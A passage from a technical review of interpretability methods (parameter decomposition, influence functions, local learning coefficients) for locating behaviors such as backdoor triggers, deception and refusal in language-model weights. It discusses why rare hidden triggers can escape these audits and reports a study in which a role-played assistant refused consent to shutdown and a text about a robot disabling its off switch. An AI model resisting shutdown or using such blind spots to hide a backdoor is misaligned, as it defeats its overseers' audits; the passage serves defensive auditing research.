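Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. To test whether components had a consistent meaning, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five texts, four of which activated the same component. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. On Qwen-3-8B, the success rate was 57% for their method and 22% for the adversarial one. Removing their components changed a chosen activation feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random components, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method. These comparisons used a single matrix per model, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues designed the adversarial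 method to decompose a whole network at once.

In principle, the stochastic and adversarial methods are less biased against rare behaviors than averaged curvature is. Suppose a component matters on a share p of tokens. On those tokens, omitting it adds an error d, while keeping it adds an importance penalty b. Averaged over all tokens, these become pd and pb, so keeping the component adds less to the loss whenever d exceeds b, however small p is.

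In practice, the training signal still shrinks with p. With p = 0.0001 and d = 5, omitting the component adds only 0.0005 to the average loss, while random removals in the 67-million-weight model added 0.13. Bushnaq and colleagues also count a component as used only if its average importance exceeds one in a million. A component fully important on only one token in 100 million would fall below that cutoff.

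The weights behind an unseen trigger do not disappear, however, because the components and a small remainder must sum to the original weights. They could end up in the remainder, in a component that appears unused, or in one that also does something else. Researchers could test this by decomposing a model with a planted trigger, using only text without the trigger. Cao and colleagues' method does not require its parts to sum to the original weights, so it could omit the trigger's weights entirely.

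### Large weights that do nothing useful

Large weights with no apparent use do not necessarily indicate a hidden behavior. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic studied such weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They rewrote the model as 331 million virtual weights, each giving the strength of a connection between two interpretable units, such as an input token and a possible next token. All these connections pass through a residual stream of only 256 numbers, so training cannot set each one independently, and some become large as a side effect of others. The researchers use the term "interference weights" for virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

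They scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight would change the output probabilities:

½ E[aᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)a].

Here a is the weight's contribution to the logits and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. The expression is half the Gauss-Newton curvature formula, with a in place of Jv. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss from removing the weight, so a negative value means the weight increases the average loss.

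The model's strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is harmful, but it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN" because other parts of the model outweigh it. Ranking connections by effectiveness instead of size brings up plausible endings such as "E", which completes "ACETYLCHOLINE".

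Across the model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But nearly half of a random sample had positive average helpfulness, so filtering still left tens of millions of weights to interpret. An earlier toy-model note in Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, suggested that understanding a whole network from its weights may depend on whether researchers can ignore interference weights.

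Both scores are averages over text, so they also dilute rare effects. A connection that lowers the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000 adds only 0.0005 to average helpfulness, and removing it would barely change the total loss. A connection from a hidden trigger could also look like the one from "IN" to "utions", since both would be large and have almost no effect on ordinary text. An auditor could tell them apart by measuring their effects on inputs that contain the trigger, but would have to find the trigger first.

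## Influence functions: tracing behaviors to training data with the same matrix

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted for more or less. They use the inverse of the curvature matrix, so the nearly flat weight directions that pruning discards can dominate the result. With K-FAC or EK-FAC, the estimate is a sum of one term per layer, which roughly locates a behavior. The estimates are poor at predicting the effect of retraining a neural network without an example, but good at predicting the effect of a smaller, more local change to the weights. In a controlled test on small language models, 26% to 86% of the top-scoring sentences had the property that the tested behavior depended on, even with the best method for each case.

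### The influence formula

Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize L, the average loss over N examples. To make one example z count for more, researchers add ε times its loss, L_z, to the average. At the new minimum θ(ε), the gradients cancel:

∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇L_z(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H(dθ/dε) + r = 0, where r is the gradient of L_z at θ*. The weights therefore move by

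dθ/dε = −H⁻¹r.

Let f be a number that measures a behavior, such as the log-probability of a particular answer, and let q be its gradient. By the chain rule, the influence of z on f is

df/dε = −qᵀH⁻¹r.

Training on z pushes the weights in the direction −r. Multiplying −r by H⁻¹ gives the resulting change in the weights, which is small in directions where the training loss curves sharply. The dot product of this change with q gives its effect on the behavior. Setting ε to 1/N adds a second copy of z, and setting it to −1/N removes z.

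Sign conventions vary. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, use the loss on a test example as f, so a positive score means z makes the prediction worse. If f is a log-probability instead, a positive score means z makes the answer more likely.

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that H has an inverse there, but neither is usually true of language models. Researchers therefore replace H with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix G + λI. For each query (the prompt and answer under study), they multiply the inverse of this matrix by q once, then take the dot product of the result with the gradient of every candidate training example.

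### Flat directions count for more

In the valley ½(100a² + b²), an equal push on both weights moves b 100 times as far as a. If q is also equal for both weights, b accounts for 99% of the influence. If the weights were the same size, Optimal Brain Damage would rank b as less important, because it multiplies by the curvature, while the influence formula divides by it.

Most examples have small gradients along flat directions, which partly offsets this effect. In the Fisher matrix, the curvature h along a direction equals the average squared gradient along it, so a typical example has a gradient component of about √h. For two typical examples, each direction then contributes about √h × √h / h = 1 to the undamped score, whatever the value of h. Flat directions dominate when the query and the training example both have unusually large gradients along them.

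Rare behaviors can produce this pattern. In the earlier example, the behavior's direction has curvature 50 on one token in 10,000, or 0.005 on average. If two examples of the behavior each have a gradient component of √50 along that direction, and damping is 0.1, the direction contributes 50/(0.005 + 0.1), or about 476, to the size of the score. A shared direction with curvature 1 contributes about 0.9 for two typical examples.

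Averaging hides this behavior from a ranking by curvature but makes it stand out in an influence score. This advantage requires a query that shows the behavior, so an auditor who has never seen a backdoor's output has no q to start from.

As the damping term λ grows, the curvature matters less and the score approaches a plain dot product between gradients. *Steering by Influence* describes the inverse as favoring examples that strengthen a chosen concept while changing the model's other predictions relatively little. On this interpretation, the formula provides some of the selectivity researchers want when locating a behavior.

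### Splitting influence by layer

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* brought the method to large language models. Researchers, mostly at Anthropic and the University of Toronto, used EK-FAC on four models with 810 million to 52 billion weights, up from a maximum of 300 million in earlier work. For most queries, they scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens. They compressed the query side of the calculation so that many queries could share one pass over the data.

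EK-FAC ignores curvature between weight matrices, so the influence becomes a sum over layers:

influence = −Σ qₗᵀ(Gₗ + λₗI)⁻¹rₗ.

Each term uses only one layer's gradients and curvature. In the exact formula, a training gradient in one layer could also change the weights in another.

The split avoids one problem with comparing raw curvature between layers, which is that curvature depends on the scale of the weights. Multiplying every weight in a layer by α divides its gradients by α and its curvature by α². The researchers set each layer's damping to a tenth of its average eigenvalue, so the damping is also divided by α² and the layer's term stays the same.

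On average, the 52-billion-weight model's influence was spread almost evenly over its layers. This average covered the 500 most influential sequences for each of 50 queries. Individual kinds of query differed:

- For famous quotations and simple facts, influence was concentrated in the upper layers.
- For mathematics, programming and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers.
- For role-playing, it was mostly in the middle layers, with some in the lower and upper ones.

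In one role-playing query, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the most influential sequence was a scene from a novel in which a computer named Hal asks its human crew to stay. Another influential sequence described a man close to death in a desert. For the smallest model, the top sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query but were about unrelated subjects, such as church history.

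Another query involved an assistant playing a superintelligent AI. When the researchers counted only the middle third of the layers, the top sequence explained why a robot told to fetch coffee might disable its own off switch. When they counted only the upper third, the top sequence was about business organizations and shared the phrase "to survive and thrive" with the assistant's answer. The middle layers thus seem to link texts by theme, and the upper layers by wording.

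Influence also depended on word order. The researchers wrote training sequences about an invented politician, Zorald Pfaff, the first president of the Republic of Astrobia. Sequences that gave the office before the name strongly influenced the model's completion of "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was", while those that gave the name first had much less influence. The researchers suggest that the two orders train different weights because lower layers represent words the model has already read and upper layers prepare the words it will predict.

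A layer's share of influence shows where extra training on a sequence would change the weights in ways that affect the answer, but testing whether the model needs that layer to produce the answer would require removing or altering it. The calculations also covered only MLP weights and used pretrained models, although the assistant's answers came from a larger, fine-tuned one. They can help explain how a response became available to the assistant, but not why fine-tuning made it likely. This seriously limits their use for studying refusal, which developers teach largely through fine-tuning.

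### Influence scores and retraining

One way to check an influence score is to remove the example, retrain the network and compare the actual effect with the predicted one. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) did this for networks of increasing size in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For a tiny flower classifier, whose Hessian they could compute exactly, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening another small network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Because the curvature was already exact, better approximations of it could not have prevented these low correlations.

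The results also depended on the test example. In a small image classifier, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. For two ImageNet test images, it was below 0.15, but retraining was not a reliable standard at that scale. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of these images fell by 0.679. A change that large could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

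Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

1. Retraining from the original starting point can lead to a different solution from continuing at the trained weights.
2. Damping keeps the weights closer to their trained values than retraining does.
3. Networks rarely finish training, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
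4. The formula is a linear approximation.
5. Researchers compute the product with the inverse only approximately.

The first three parts, which reflect a difference in what the two methods measure, caused most of the mismatch in every neural network tested. The last two are errors in the calculation and were usually at least ten times smaller.

They then defined a quantity that excludes the first three parts, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To find the effect of removing z, they minimize

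mean of D(θ, θˢ) − εL_z(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained weights and D is the Bregman divergence between the new and original outputs, the measure CrispEdit also uses. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the weights close to their trained values. The table shows the correlation between influence estimates and three measures of the change in test loss, for image classifiers trained on handwritten digits.

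| Network | Retraining from the start | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Each network's correlations were computed from only 20 removed examples, and the rank correlation with the PBRF was lower for some networks, such as LeNet (0.52). Even so, influence functions correlate much more strongly with the PBRF than with retraining. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate the PBRF accurately and are not inherently fragile.

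The PBRF may be a poor guide for a developer who wants to prevent a behavior by filtering the training data, because that developer needs to know what retraining would do. It is closer to what is needed for locating a behavior in an existing model, because it describes a change that strengthens the behavior and leaves other predictions alone. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* used the PBRF to check its estimates on the 810-million-weight model. EK-FAC matched the PBRF about as well as LiSSA, a much slower iterative method, and better than a plain dot product between gradients. The researchers still expected influence functions to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

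Retraining also gives different models on different runs, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore try to predict how a dataset changes the whole distribution of outputs over many training runs. Suppose removing an example raises a test loss by 1 in half the runs and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The average effect is zero, even though removing the example changes the loss in every run.

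Mlodozeniec and colleagues found real training examples that drastically change the distribution of a model's outputs across training runs without necessarily changing the average. A single retrained model is therefore a weak test of an influence score, because it is only one sample from that distribution. They also derived influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation, which traces a small change in the data through every training step. Their derivation does not require the loss to be convex, so the formula has some justification in neural networks even where the original argument fails.

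### A test with filtered training data

High-scoring examples can look relevant to a human reader without being the source of a behavior. *Under the Influence*, from November 2026, tested this in GPT-2-style models by controlling what each model could learn:

1. The researchers chose a grammatical pattern or a fact and removed the training sentences that contained it.
2. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text.
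3. They kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly.
4. They scored about 5 million training sentences for their influence on these questions and counted how many of the top ten contained the removed pattern or fact.

Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The score was the influence on the correct sentence minus the influence on the incorrect one. The fact questions came from a benchmark about relations such as a country's capital. The researchers counted a fact as learned only if the model's answer was correct for all three wordings of the question.

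They trained several models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and one model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They compared three choices of curvature matrix. GradSim ignores curvature by using the identity matrix. TrackStar uses an empirical Fisher computed from compressed gradients on both training and test examples. K-FAC uses labels sampled from the model. The table gives results for the 5.6-billion-token model and the Wikipedia model, with the best of the three methods in the last column.

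| Pattern or fact | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, filtered text | Top-ten sentences that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" (not "all cars") | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |
| Word order in questions with "which" or "what" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
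| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | up to 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | up to 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, TrackStar did best on facts by a small margin, and GradSim was consistently the weakest, so accounting for curvature helped. But BM25, a keyword search that uses no model, found reflexives perfectly and tied with the best influence method on word order in questions. The influence methods beat BM25 on the other two patterns and on facts.

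Sentences without the target pattern were often still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to match "boy" with "himself". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top sentences from Wikipedia named only one of the two things in the relation, such as Paris without France, and 19% named both. This may partly reflect how the model learned, since it could still recall most of the facts it knew even after the researchers removed the sentences supporting them. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top sentences, overlapping with the 66%. The researchers attribute these fragments to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

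For reflexives and words like "anymore", subtracting the influence on an incorrect sentence was essential because scores for the correct sentence alone mostly reflected other features. A study of refusal would face the same problem, because the influence on a written refusal includes the influence on its grammar, politeness and topic. Researchers could subtract the influence on a compliant answer to the same request, although the two answers would differ in more than one word.

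The experiment tested only which sentences scored highly and did not check the split by layer. It also used small models, one training run per model and dataset, and patterns that researchers can find with a filter. No such filter exists for deception, but researchers could create two training sets that are identical except that one includes documents teaching a deceptive behavior, then check whether those documents score highly.

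### Why correcting the eigenvalues changed little

In a supplementary test, *Under the Influence* compared K-FAC with EK-FAC, which re-measures the eigenvalues. With damping of 0.1, an average of 56.1% of the top ten sentences contained the target pattern under EK-FAC, compared with 55.9% under K-FAC. The two methods' sentence rankings correlated at 0.97 or higher. The researchers decided that re-measuring the eigenvalues was not worth a second pass over the data. However, Hong and colleagues found that K-FAC's eigenvalues caused most of its error in small networks for much of training.

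Damping could explain much of the difference. Suppose a direction has a true curvature of 0.01 and K-FAC estimates it as 0.0001, which can happen when an input appears in 1% of examples. Without damping, the inverses are 100 and 10,000, so K-FAC's is 100 times too large. With damping of 0.1, they become 9.1 and 10.0, a difference of about 10%. Hong and colleagues removed directions with very small eigenvalues but did not use damping this strong.

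The two studies also measured different things. Hong and colleagues' error measure heavily penalizes underestimated curvature. A search for the top ten sentences needs only the right order, and each sentence's score sums contributions from many directions, so errors in individual directions can cancel. The result therefore does not show that K-FAC's eigenvalues are good enough to rank the directions themselves, which locating a behavior in the weights requires.

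Zhu and Cangelosi also favor EK-FAC. They derive a bound on its error that depends only on its eigenvalues, and infer that the error is much smaller than LiSSA's in large models. But their derivation assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exactly right, an assumption that did not hold in Hong and colleagues' networks.

Other details of the calculation mattered more than the eigenvalue correction. *Under the Influence* also tested the compressed-query method that made the 52-billion-weight calculation feasible. That method's rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from methods that compress every gradient by random projection. Its top-ten results were at most 6 percentage points worse than the best method's, so the methods differed less in how many relevant sentences they found than in how they ordered the rest. This comparison used only 16 questions per pattern.

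### Safety research with influence functions

Most influence studies measure a behavior by the log-probability of a text that shows it. *Under the Influence* (Kowal et al., 2026) found that this tends to surface training examples related to generic concepts in the text instead of the trait under study. Measuring the trait itself was a more direct way to find examples related to it. The formula allows this because f can be any differentiable function of the weights, such as the strength of an internal activation associated with sycophancy. The result then depends on whether that activation represents sycophancy.

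*Steering by Influence* contrasts texts for the same reason. It measures the average log-probability per token of a completion that expresses a concept, minus that of one that does not. The researchers compute its gradient for many pairs of completions, scale each gradient to length one and average them to obtain q. They then use EK-FAC to score example texts separately at each layer.

The researchers use the scores to improve activation steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. Steering methods usually learn this change by comparing average activations on texts with and without a concept. Here, the researchers give more weight at each layer to examples with higher influence at that layer. In tests on reducing toxicity, introducing chosen objects and increasing truthfulness, this worked better than weighting every example equally, and it largely preserved the model's other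 abilities.

Influence also ranked the examples very differently from activation similarity, so the gradients and curvature supplied information that the activations did not. The scores cannot show which layer matters most for a concept, because the researchers standardize them within each layer. The improvement over activation methods also does not show how much the curvature contributed, since a plain dot product between gradients would add information too. *Under the Influence* notes that Jaburi and colleagues (2025), who used data attribution against emergent misalignment, found that the identity matrix and EK-FAC often performed equally well.

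Kreer and colleagues (2025) proposed Bayesian influence functions, which avoid the Hessian altogether. Instead of inverting a matrix, they sample many weight settings near the trained one, favoring those with low loss, and measure how f and the loss on z vary together. If the probability of a setting is proportional to exp(−L/T), where T controls how widely the samples spread, the influence is

−Cov(f, L_z)/T.

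For a loss that is exactly quadratic, the weights in these samples have covariance TH⁻¹. If f and L_z are also linear in the weights, then Cov(f, L_z) = T qᵀH⁻¹r, and the expression reduces to the classical formula, −qᵀH⁻¹r. For other losses, the samples also reflect the shape of the loss beyond its second derivatives, and they include interactions between layers that K-FAC ignores. But the covariance is not computed as a sum over layers. To locate a behavior with it, researchers could sample the weights of one layer at a time while holding the others fixed.

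## The local learning coefficient: measuring volume instead of curvature

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how fast the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks. In theory, it accounts for directions that affect the loss but have no curvature at the trained weights, which the Hessian misses. But researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights around the trained ones, and the sampling settings they use for large language models can make the estimate miss those directions too. Researchers have used versions of the LLC for single attention heads to identify known mechanisms in a transformer with 3 million weights, but those experiments did not measure refusal, deception or any other safety-relevant behavior.

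### Directions the Hessian misses

Suppose the loss exceeds its minimum by K = a² + b⁴, where a and b are two weights. At a = b = 0, the second derivative is 2 for a and 0 for b. In the Hessian, b therefore looks the same as a weight the network never uses, yet moving b from 0 to 1 raises the loss as much as moving a from 0 to 1.

The weight b differs from an unused weight in how far it can move before the loss rises by a tolerance ε. On its own, a can move by ε^½ and b by ε^¼. If ε = 0.0001, a can move by 0.01 and b by 0.1, while an unused weight could move any distance. The area of acceptable settings is proportional to ε^½ × ε^¼ = ε^¾, and the exponent, ¾, is the LLC. The weight a contributes ½ to the LLC, b contributes ¼, and an unused weight would contribute nothing.

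The same thing happens in the two-layer network with output ab if the target is 0. Its loss, ½a²b², is zero whenever either weight is zero. At a = b = 0, raising both weights increases the loss, but the Hessian doesn't capture this because all its entries are zero. The LLC at that point is ½.

### The volume law

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, consider the volume V(ε) of weight settings near the trained weights whose loss is within ε of the trained loss. As ε approaches zero,

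V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that has a smaller effect. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so the LLC is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that meet the halved tolerance. The law comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models where many weight settings compute the same function.

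If the loss curves upward in every direction, the weights can move a distance proportional to √ε along each one. With d weights, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so the LLC is d/2, half the number of weights. Steepness affects only the constant factor c. The losses ½(100a² + b²) and ½(a² + b²) both have an LLC of 1, although the low-loss region of the first is a tenth as large. So the LLC does not measure the differences in steepness that pruning depends on.

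The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids the scaling problem that makes raw curvature hard to compare between layers. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged. In the network with output ab and a target of 1, the LLC is ½ both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the loss curvature along each weight differs by a factor of 100 between the two settings.

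Exact values of the local learning coefficient are known for only a few kinds of network. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The bound is half the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, plus a term for the directions in which that matrix is zero. In the example K = a² + b⁴, the corresponding parts are ½ and ¼. The bound matches known values for networks with one input but can exceed the true value for networks with more.

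### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw weight settings w near the trained weights w*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

L is the average loss over n examples. The first term favors settings with low loss, and the second keeps them close to w*. The estimate is

LLC ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

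The volume law explains why this works. We write τ for nβ and ignore the second term in the exponent. If V(ε) = cε^λ, the density of settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by exactly ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). When each setting is weighted by e^(−τε), the average excess loss is λ/τ, and multiplying by τ gives λ.

The sampling method, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), is a noisy version of ordinary training. It starts at w* and repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of data, moves the weights slightly downhill, pulls them back toward w*, and adds random noise. Researchers discard the early steps, when the samples are still spreading out, and average the loss over the rest.

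The result depends on three main settings:

- **Temperature, 1/β.** A higher temperature lets the samples reach settings with higher loss. Theory recommends β = 1/log n.
- **Localization strength, γ.** If the pull toward w* is too weak, the samples may drift to settings with a lower loss than the trained weights, which makes the estimate negative. If it is too strong, the samples reflect the pull instead of the shape of the loss.
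- **Step size.** If the steps are too small, the samples do not spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the calculation fail.

In Lau and colleagues' experience, the step size matters most. To check it, they recommend calculating the probability that a related sampler, which accepts or rejects each step based on its numerical error, would accept the step. They aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that the settings needed tuning to keep the calculation stable.

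### A soft count of curved directions

For a quadratic loss, the estimate has an exact formula. Let μ be the curvature along each eigenvector of the Hessian and δ the distance moved along it. The excess loss is ½Σμδ², so the sampling probability is proportional to

exp(−½ Σ(τμ + γ)δ²).

Each δ therefore follows a normal distribution with variance 1/(τμ + γ), and the average excess loss is ½Σ μ/(τμ + γ). Multiplying by τ and writing r² for 1/γ gives

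estimate = ½ Σ τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ).

Here r is the typical distance the samples move along a perfectly flat direction. A direction with curvature far above γ/τ adds about ½ to the estimate, one far below it adds almost nothing, and one exactly at γ/τ adds ¼. The estimate is therefore half of a soft count of the directions with curvature above γ/τ. For three directions with curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01, the estimate is 0.5 when γ/τ is 10, 1.0 when γ/τ is 0.1, and 1.45 when γ/τ is 0.001.

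Where the Fisher matrix approximates the Hessian well, its eigenvalues can serve as the μ in the formula, and γ/τ plays the same role as damping in influence functions. Researchers could therefore use EK-FAC's eigenvalues to predict the LLC estimate that the sampler should return. A mismatch would mean that the eigenvalues are wrong, that the samples have not spread out fully, or that the loss is not quadratic over the distance the samples cover.

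The threshold differs greatly between published studies. For their largest test networks, Lau and colleagues used γ = 1 and a τ of about 72,000, which follows from a million examples and the recommended temperature. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used γ = 300 and τ = 30 for Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The table shows what an ideal sampler would return for K = a² + b⁴ with each pair of settings.

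| Settings | Threshold | Contribution of a | Contribution of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact LLC | None | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| γ = 1, τ = 72,000 | 0.000014 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| γ = 300, τ = 30 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.084 |

With the second pair, the pull toward w* keeps b so close to zero that b⁴ barely affects the samples. The estimate then misses the kind of direction that motivated the LLC. Unlike the LLC, it also depends on the scale of the weights, because rescaling a layer can move its curvatures across the threshold.

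### How reliable the estimates are

The strongest evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, whose exact learning coefficients are known. These networks multiply several weight matrices without any nonlinear function between them. Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely matched the exact values. In some runs the sampler diverged and gave no estimate.

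No exact LLC values are known for large transformers. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) obtains exact values in another setting and suggests using them to further test the SGLD estimator. Wang and colleagues, who adapted the LLC to single attention heads, acknowledge that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of their values for transformers, but they expect heads with higher estimates to have higher true values.

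Indirect checks give some support. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values (how much of the earlier steps carries over into later ones). Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLC estimates and better accuracy on new images. Most of these networks had reached zero training loss, so the training loss could not be used to distinguish them.

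Urdshals and colleagues checked the LLC estimates in much larger models. They reasoned that a model with a higher LLC should be harder to compress, because its low-loss region is smaller. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters to a limited number of values, and found the fewest values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over selected ranges of training checkpoints, the number of values needed rose with the estimated LLC, and a straight line explained at least 98% of the variation.

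This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both quantities generally rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the number of values against the training step gives similar curves. Their theory predicts that the number of bits per weight grows by the change in LLC divided by the number of weights, multiplied by log₂(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5, the logarithm is 1. The LLC estimates were only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, so the predicted change for the largest models is less than a millionth of a bit, and the observed relationship must have some other explanation.

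Urdshals and colleagues list the low values as a problem. The soft count partly explains them, since an estimate of 300 with a threshold of 10 could mean that about 600 directions have curvature well above 10. Short sampling runs could also contribute. The Pythia runs had 100 or 200 steps, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for the linear networks, although they used a different version of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight. Even with these short runs, a single estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

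They also acknowledge that the mathematical guarantees for SGLD may not apply to neural networks, and that the temperature affects the results more than it should in theory. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model with the same settings throughout, assuming that the errors stay similar. That assumption is harder to defend when comparing different parts of a model, because their weights can have very different scales.

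Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, object that SGLD needs many passes over the data before its samples settle. They measure the volume itself instead of its exponent. They move from the trained weights in random directions until the model's predictions have changed by a set amount, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and calculate the volume from the distances. They estimate that random initial weights would land in the region around the trained 31-million-weight Pythia model about once in 10^360,000,000 attempts.

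Their measure has two advantages for locating behaviors. It retains the steepness that the LLC discards, and, like the behavioral loss, it does not require the model to have reached a minimum of its training loss. But a few random directions can miss the widest parts of the region, which leads to a huge underestimate of its volume. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using curvature estimates to find flatter directions and sampling those more often.

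### The LLC of a single attention head

A single LLC for a whole model cannot show where a behavior is. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two refinements, which can be combined. The weight-refined LLC freezes every weight outside one component, such as an attention head, and samples only the weights inside it. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen kind of text instead of the training data.

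Because refined LLCs are measured with the other weights frozen, they do not add up to the LLC of the whole model. In the network with output ab and a target of 1, each weight has a refined LLC of ½, but the whole network's LLC is also ½ rather than 1, because a change in one weight can compensate for a change in the other. Refined LLCs leave out such interactions between components, much as K-FAC leaves out curvature between matrices.

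Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Some heads were induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. For example, after "the cat" has appeared once, they help predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. Other heads mainly helped predict multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, usually three or four, that may have gaps between the tokens. The researchers tracked each head's refined LLC during training and grouped the curves automatically. The groups matched the types of head the researchers had identified from attention patterns and ablation.

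In the second layer, heads with higher values tended to have memorized more multigrams, while heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, had lower values. Wang and colleagues needed the values from throughout training, not just the final ones, to sort the heads confidently. This limits the method for models whose developers have not released earlier checkpoints.

A low value does not always mean that a component does something simple. Lau and colleagues make this point in reply to a criticism by Skalse (2023), who argued that it is circular to explain a network's preference for simple functions by its preference for a low LLC. They give the example of a model with a single weight w that outputs

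w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x),

where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is ½ at w = 1, where the model computes the simple function, and only 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes the lookup table. The LLC measures how precisely the weights must be set in a particular network, which need not match the complexity of the task.

Two induction heads had nearly identical refined LLCs on general text, but one had a much higher refined LLC on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code. When they ablated each head in turn, the model's predictions that worsened most without this head tended to involve punctuation and special characters. This is some of the best evidence that refined LLCs can help locate a behavior, because Wang and colleagues used them to correctly predict the result of an intervention.

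They also found signs that heads in the two layers work together. During training, the values for first-layer multigram heads fell on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only simple multigrams. This suggested that the heads were shifting from simple multigrams to another role. Patching activations between heads supported this idea by showing that a second-layer bracket-matching head had come to rely on first-layer heads for nested brackets.

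Researchers could apply the same approach to refusal by comparing each head's LLC on refusals with its LLC on ordinary text. But the trained weights are rarely at a minimum of the loss on a particular set of refusals, so the estimates could be negative. Using a behavioral loss would avoid this. A harder problem is that the LLC counts directions without measuring how steep they are. If refusal depended on one very steep direction in a head, that direction would add at most ½ to the head's LLC, and the head could rank below another with many mildly curved directions.

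### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how a component responds to a small change in the data. Let φ be the rise in loss when only the weights of one component vary. If a small share of the training data shifts toward some other text, the samples around w* also shift, which changes the average of φ. The susceptibility is the rate of this change, divided by nβ. For a single token, it equals

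χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on that token and L is the average loss. Researchers can therefore calculate it from samples drawn with the original data. The formula closely resembles the Bayesian influence function, with the component's loss in place of the model's output on a test example.

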